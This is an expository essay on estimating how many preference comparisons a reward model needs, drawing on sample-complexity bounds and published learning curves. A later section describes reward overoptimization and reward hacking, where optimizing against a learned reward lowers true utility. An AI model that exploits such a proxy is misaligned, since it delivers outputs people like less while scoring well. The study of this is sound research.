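Letting people answer "neither" gives the learner better information. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, a person rejected an option only if another was better on both of her aims. From 100 such choices among 60 options, their method recovered two utility functions that implied the same choices as hers. This was a single example with one varying feature, and it gives no guarantee about how many choices are needed in general.

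Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, provide such a guarantee for a different model. They extend the Bradley–Terry model to four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. With d features and m aims, the number of comparisons that is enough grows as

m³d² log(1/δ)/ε²,

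where ε is the allowed KL divergence between the true and predicted answers. For two aims and 10 features, with ε and δ at 5%, this gives about 960,000 comparisons, leaving out logarithmic factors, constants, and the limits on the size of the weights and features. Going from two aims to three multiplies the number by about 3.4. This is only an upper bound, and the true requirement may be much lower.

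The guarantee assumes the computer finds the weights with the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that, with more than one aim, this is not an easy (convex) optimization problem for any model that gives sensible answers in extreme cases. An ordinary search may stop at weights that fit better than nearby ones but aren't the best overall. Their bound on the resulting error includes a term that is proportional to how often people answer "incomparable" and doesn't shrink with more data.

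Even a perfect fit may not reveal the separate aims. The model's answer probabilities depend only on the sum of the differences between two options across aims and on how spread out those differences are. With two aims, the learner can recover each one, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of aims fit equally well. For example, suppose a driver cares about speed, safety and comfort. A route that is better than the alternative by 3 on speed and equal on safety and comfort has differences of (3, 0, 0). One that is worse by 1 on speed and better by 2 on safety and comfort has differences of (−1, 2, 2). Both sets have the same sum and spread, so the model predicts the same answers, even though only the second route involves a trade-off. A learner can still find the route with the highest total utility, but can't tell from the comparisons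 how much safety the driver would give up for speed.

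## Estimating the data a reward model needs

Suppose a developer wants a reward model that is a linear score on 4,096 features. The features come from a pretrained language model whose parameters stay fixed, so the comparisons only have to determine 4,096 weights. The table applies the earlier formulas for pairwise comparisons, with ε and δ both at 5% and constants set to one. The last column inverts these formulas to show what 10,000 comparisons would guarantee.

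| Assumption about the choices | Comparisons needed | Guarantee from 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 82,000 | At least 59% of forecasts correct |
| The best weights mispredict 15% of choices | 330,000 | Nothing better than guessing |
| None | 1.6 million | Nothing better than guessing |

In an experiment with four public datasets, Pukdee and colleagues trained this kind of score on 10,000 pairs, and the best of the four ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly. That figure may overstate how well the method predicts people's choices, because the test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Its developers built it from the same language model that supplied the features, so the features may suit its judgments better than people's. Still, even the weakest of the four training sets gave 74%, although the formulas that apply to real choices, which contain mistakes,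 gave no guarantee.

### Why the bounds are so pessimistic

The formulas cover the worst possible distribution of pairs, in which each pair tests only one weight. Two real answers usually differ in most of their features, so a choice between them gives some information about many weights.

Features also tend to vary together, which statisticians describe with the effective dimension. Each independent direction in which the pairs vary contributes its variance divided by the sum of that variance and the strength of the penalty on large weights, and the effective dimension is the total of these contributions. A direction with far more variance than the penalty counts as almost 1, and one with far less counts as almost 0. If the variances fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the penalty is 1/10,000, then 4,096 features have an effective dimension of only about 154. Putting 154 in place of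 d lowers the first count in the table to 3,100 and the last to 63,000. This substitution is a rule of thumb, not a theorem about error rates, but the developer can make it before paying for any labels because it depends only on the features.

When margins are large, the number of comparisons needed can be independent of the number of features. Suppose some set of weights ranks every pair correctly, and every pair's difference vector lies at least a twentieth of the longest vector's length from the boundary. A result about the perceptron, one of the first learning algorithms, then implies an average error rate of at most 20²/(N + 1) after N comparisons. About 8,000 comparisons bring this bound down to 5%. Choices that contain mistakes never meet the condition exactly, but pairs with a clear winner come much closer to it than near-ties do.

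Pretraining probably helps on both counts. A language model that can write good answers already represents much of what separates them from bad ones. Training on comparisons then mostly has to find a direction that stands out in the model's features, which would not be the case with four thousand arbitrary features.

### Learning curves from 2022

Measured learning curves are a better guide to how many comparisons a developer should buy, since the number can't be worked out from any of the above. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true utility. They could then generate 100,000 comparisons without human labelers and check every smaller reward model against those scores.

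With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, did little better than chance. Beyond that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on four times as many new comparisons substantially raised the true utility of the optimized outputs, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't raise it.

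Anthropic fitted a formula to reward models trained on comparisons about helpfulness, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022):

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(N/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters. If the logarithms are natural, each doubling of the data adds one percentage point and each doubling of the model adds half a point. A model with 100 billion parameters would then get 72% right after 80,000 comparisons, and would need about 17 million to reach 80%. The formula is only a local fit, since it would eventually pass 100%. It also didn't carry over to comparisons of summaries, where accuracy changed abruptly between models with 200 million and 13 billion parameters.

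### Millions of comparisons

Few developers can pay for 17 million human judgments, but forum votes are free. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built 15 million comparisons by taking questions from Stack Exchange and pairing answers with different net votes. They trained language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tested them on other datasets during training.

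More data kept helping models of every size to spot answers that contained planted errors or were well written but off topic. On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and programming, more data helped the largest model on every test and the smallest on none. On tests of subjective preference, where the labels were opinions about which answer was better, more data didn't help models of any size.

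Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Early in training, a model was right on 82% of the validation pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. Much of the data therefore went into teaching the model not to favor longer answers. Some of the subjective tests also reward length, so a model that stopped relying on it could score lower on them.

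The same thing happened when the 72-billion-parameter model was used to pick the best of 256 answers. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark whose AI judge tends to favor long answers, results were best after 600,000 pairs. On Arena-Hard, whose judge is instructed to value conciseness, results kept improving until 10 million pairs. The amount of useful data therefore depends partly on the judge.

They also trained the same model on three human preference datasets, with and without the forum pairs first. These are some of the accuracies for 72 billion parameters, adjusted for length and formatting:

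| Training comparisons | Crowd preferences | Mathematics | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 64.8% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| 100,000 | 65.1% | 72.8% | 69.6% |
| 800,000 | 68.1% | 79.4% | 60.5% |
| 7,000, after the forum pairs | 66.7% | 77.2% | 70.3% |

The datasets in the first three rows differ in source as well as size, so those rows do not form a true learning curve. Training on the largest dataset evidently hurt the model's judgments of harmlessness. The last row is more encouraging for a developer with a small budget, because a model first trained on forum votes did better with 7,000 comparisons than a model without that training did with 100,000, both on crowd preferences and on all eight tests with correct answers.

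The choice of forum made a large difference. With 800,000 pairs from each source, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.7% on one general benchmark after training on Stack Exchange, 66.1% after Quora and 59.5% after Reddit. Training only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board gave 75.0%.

### What a good label is worth

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets, many of them labeled by language models. In a test on an early version of this collection, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a starting set of about 80,000 didn't improve the model, but adding curated pairs improved it steadily. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion, on the average of six benchmarks.

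Random errors can't explain why the 12 million pairs were useless. If 35% of their labels had been wrong at random, the factor of (1 − 2η)² in the earlier formula for random mistakes would be 0.09, and the pairs would still have been as informative as about a million correctly labeled ones. The errors must have been systematic, or the pairs must have had little to do with what the benchmarks test.

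People first checked a small number of pairs under strict rules. The developers then searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong, and had language models label them, using similar pairs that people had checked as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. Reward models and language models then filtered the remaining millions of pairs without further human help.

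Liu and colleagues tested parts of this process in a single round. Curation by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples improved their labels by about 0.9 points. In a separate test of human labeling, the amount of care mattered even more:

| What the human labelers had | Gain in average score |
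|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a full set of rules | 3.2 |

A quick human label may therefore be worth little more than an AI label. Liu and colleagues also took discarded pairs whose labels their checks had judged to be backwards, reversed the labels, and added the pairs to the training data. Their best model's average score then rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

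### The limit set by disagreement

However good the reward model, it can't predict labels on which people disagree. Suppose two randomly chosen people label the same pairs independently and agree on a share A of them. The highest accuracy any model can reach on one person's labels is then somewhere between

A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2.

The lower figure applies if everyone agrees on some pairs and chooses at random on the rest, and the upper figure if all pairs are equally hard.

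| Agreement between two people | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 65% | 65% to 77% |
| 73% | 73% to 84% |
| 80% | 80% to 89% |
| 90% | 90% to 95% |

OpenAI reported in 2022 that the people who labeled data for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A reward model that matched 80% of such labels could be close to perfect, and a developer who demanded 90% would waste money on comparisons.

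Agreement varies with the task and the labelers, so a figure from one project doesn't settle the limit on accuracy for another. The limit can't be lower than what some model has already achieved. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the reward models of Wang and colleagues in *WorldPM* reached 63% to 69%, but the best models of Liu and colleagues scored 77% and 80% on the same benchmark. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Wang and colleagues adjusted for style, and the public data that Liu and colleagues collected might include some of the same votes. Still, the lack of progress on subjective tests in *WorldPM* probably had more to do with the training data than with disagreement among voters.

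### How much optimization the data can support

A developer needs more than accuracy on a fixed test set. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimization moves the system toward outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect for best-of-N sampling. If K is the KL divergence from the original system, the gain in true utility followed the formula

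a√K − bK,

where a and b depend on the reward model. The gain rises at first, peaks when √K = a/(2b), and then falls. They chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve and used much more KL divergence to get the same improvement, so a safe value of K for one method may not suit another. More comparisons raised the peak and reduced the decline, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data.

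Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply such a rule. In their model, the utilities of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the answers is relevant to any given request. They prove that no method can gain more than

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pN)))

from N comparisons. The second term comes from counting answers. N comparisons involve at most 2N answers, of which about 2pN are relevant to a request, and the learner knows nothing about the rest. The best it can do is find the highest of 2pN random draws, which is about √(2 ln(2pN)) standard deviations above the average. The first term reflects the fact that a KL divergence of K allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of e^K answers. They also show that a learner can get within a constant factor of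 this limit by comparing every pair in a fixed set of about √(2N) answers.

If 1% of answers are relevant to a request, the formula gives:

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain, in standard deviations | Drafts in best-of-N sampling that use up this limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 550 |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 5,400 |
| 1 million | 4.5 | 54,000 |

A hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit by only 37%. With that data, a developer can justify using about a hundred times as many drafts, but using that many without it mostly adds risk.

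To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on those labels. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest true score that best-of-N sampling reached with up to 8,192 drafts. For the smallest model, a curve proportional to √(ln N), plus a constant, explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for growth in proportion to √N and 57.1% for growth in proportion to N. The pattern also held when they added Bradley–Terry noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels. A perfect reward model would have matched only 66.4% of those noisy labels, so low accuracy on them doesn't rule out useful scores.

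The experiment is good evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Growth in proportion to ln N fitted almost as well for the smallest model, and slightly better with noisy labels. The researchers increased the number of comparisons only by adding requests, with 300 comparisons for each, so a dataset with one comparison per request might behave differently. They also picked the best number of drafts using the true scores, which a developer can't see. One smooth curve fits the results from 600 comparisons upward, so the threshold of 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found may be specific to their older models.

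### Biased feedback

Systematic errors in the labels are harder to deal with than random ones. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) considers people who give biased answers on a fraction α of requests. According to the abstract, Gaikwad proves that any learner then needs exponentially many samples, unless it has a "calibration oracle" that identifies the affected requests.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

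- Requests arrive at random, and the learner decides which ones to ask about.
- There are two possible utility functions, which differ only on the affected requests.
- On those requests, labels favor the truly better answer with probability ½ + s under one utility function and ½ − s under the other.
- On all other requests, labels are coin flips.

If g is the average utility at stake, the theorem states that after N comparisons the regret is at least

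(g/4) × e^(−Nακ), where κ is approximately 8s².

The bound allows regret to shrink exponentially as N grows, so it doesn't imply that the learner needs exponentially many comparisons. Suppose α = 5%, s = 0.1 and g = 0.05, which is the largest g possible if utilities run from 0 to 1. To get regret down to 0.005, the bound requires only about 230 comparisons. Gaikwad's method with the oracle looks at about 2,300 requests and asks people about 115 of them. The number of comparisons and the number of requests both grow in proportion to 1/(αs²), so by these formulas the oracle saves labels but doesn't remove an exponential data requirement.

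Under the assumptions, some preferences can't be learned from any number of labels, which is a worse problem than the theorem describes. Suppose 5% of requests are legal questions, and people prefer the longer of two answers to them 60% of the time. Either the longer answer is better and people are right 60% of the time, or the shorter one is better and they are right 40% of the time. The labels look the same in both cases, so regret stays at g/2 or more in at least one of them, however many labels are collected. This is missing from the proof because its calculation assumes the learner can see whether each label is correct.

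If an oracle flags legal questions, the developer knows not to trust the labels on them, but not whether to reverse those labels. Trusted labels, such as a lawyer's judgments, can show which to do. If the lawyer is right 90% of the time and the bias has the same direction on all legal questions, the majority of ten such judgments identifies the right world with at least 95% confidence. If the direction varies by topic, each topic needs its own trusted labels.

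Flagging still helps the developer decide which requests the lawyer should review. Gaikwad suggests finding suspect requests by looking for large errors on a small audited set, or for disagreement between two models. The first method already uses trusted labels. The second can fail if both models have learned the same bias, as they might if most labelers favor long answers. The reversed labels that helped Liu and colleagues also depended on a set of pairs that people had checked carefully.

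### From features to a number of comparisons

The following example uses 4,096 frozen features. The target is an accuracy within 5 percentage points of the best linear score, with 95% confidence.

1. **Calculate the effective dimension** from unlabeled pairs of the kind the system will produce. Suppose it is 150.
2. **Measure the noise.** Two people carefully label the same 500 pairs and agree on 80%. The highest possible accuracy is then 80% to 89%, so even the best weights will mispredict at least 11% of choices. Assume 15%.
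3. **Make a first estimate.** The formula (d + ln(1/δ))(ν + ε)/ε² gives about 12,000 comparisons with the effective dimension and 330,000 with all 4,096 features. A pilot study has to show which is closer.
4. **Run the pilot.** Collect 4,000 comparisons and train on 1,000, 2,000 and then all of them. Suppose the accuracies on separate test pairs are 70.0%, 74.0% and 76.8%. The second gain is 0.7 times the first, which is the pattern when the remaining shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Continuing the curve gives a limit of 83.7%, and the model gets within 5 points of it at about 7,500 comparisons. Getting within 2 points would take about 47,000.
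5. **Write down the forecast and test it.** The curve predicts 78.7% at 7,500 comparisons. Measure the accuracy on 2,000 new pairs with carefully checked labels, which gives a standard error of about 0.9 points. If accuracy is still near 76.8%, the curve has probably flattened early, and better labels, more varied pairs or other features will help more than another batch of the same data.
6. **Test the optimized system.** Use the reward model to pick the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 drafts, and have people compare the results with the original system's answers. If the scores keep rising while people like the answers less, the reward model needs comparisons of those outputs, even if it passed the test in step 5.
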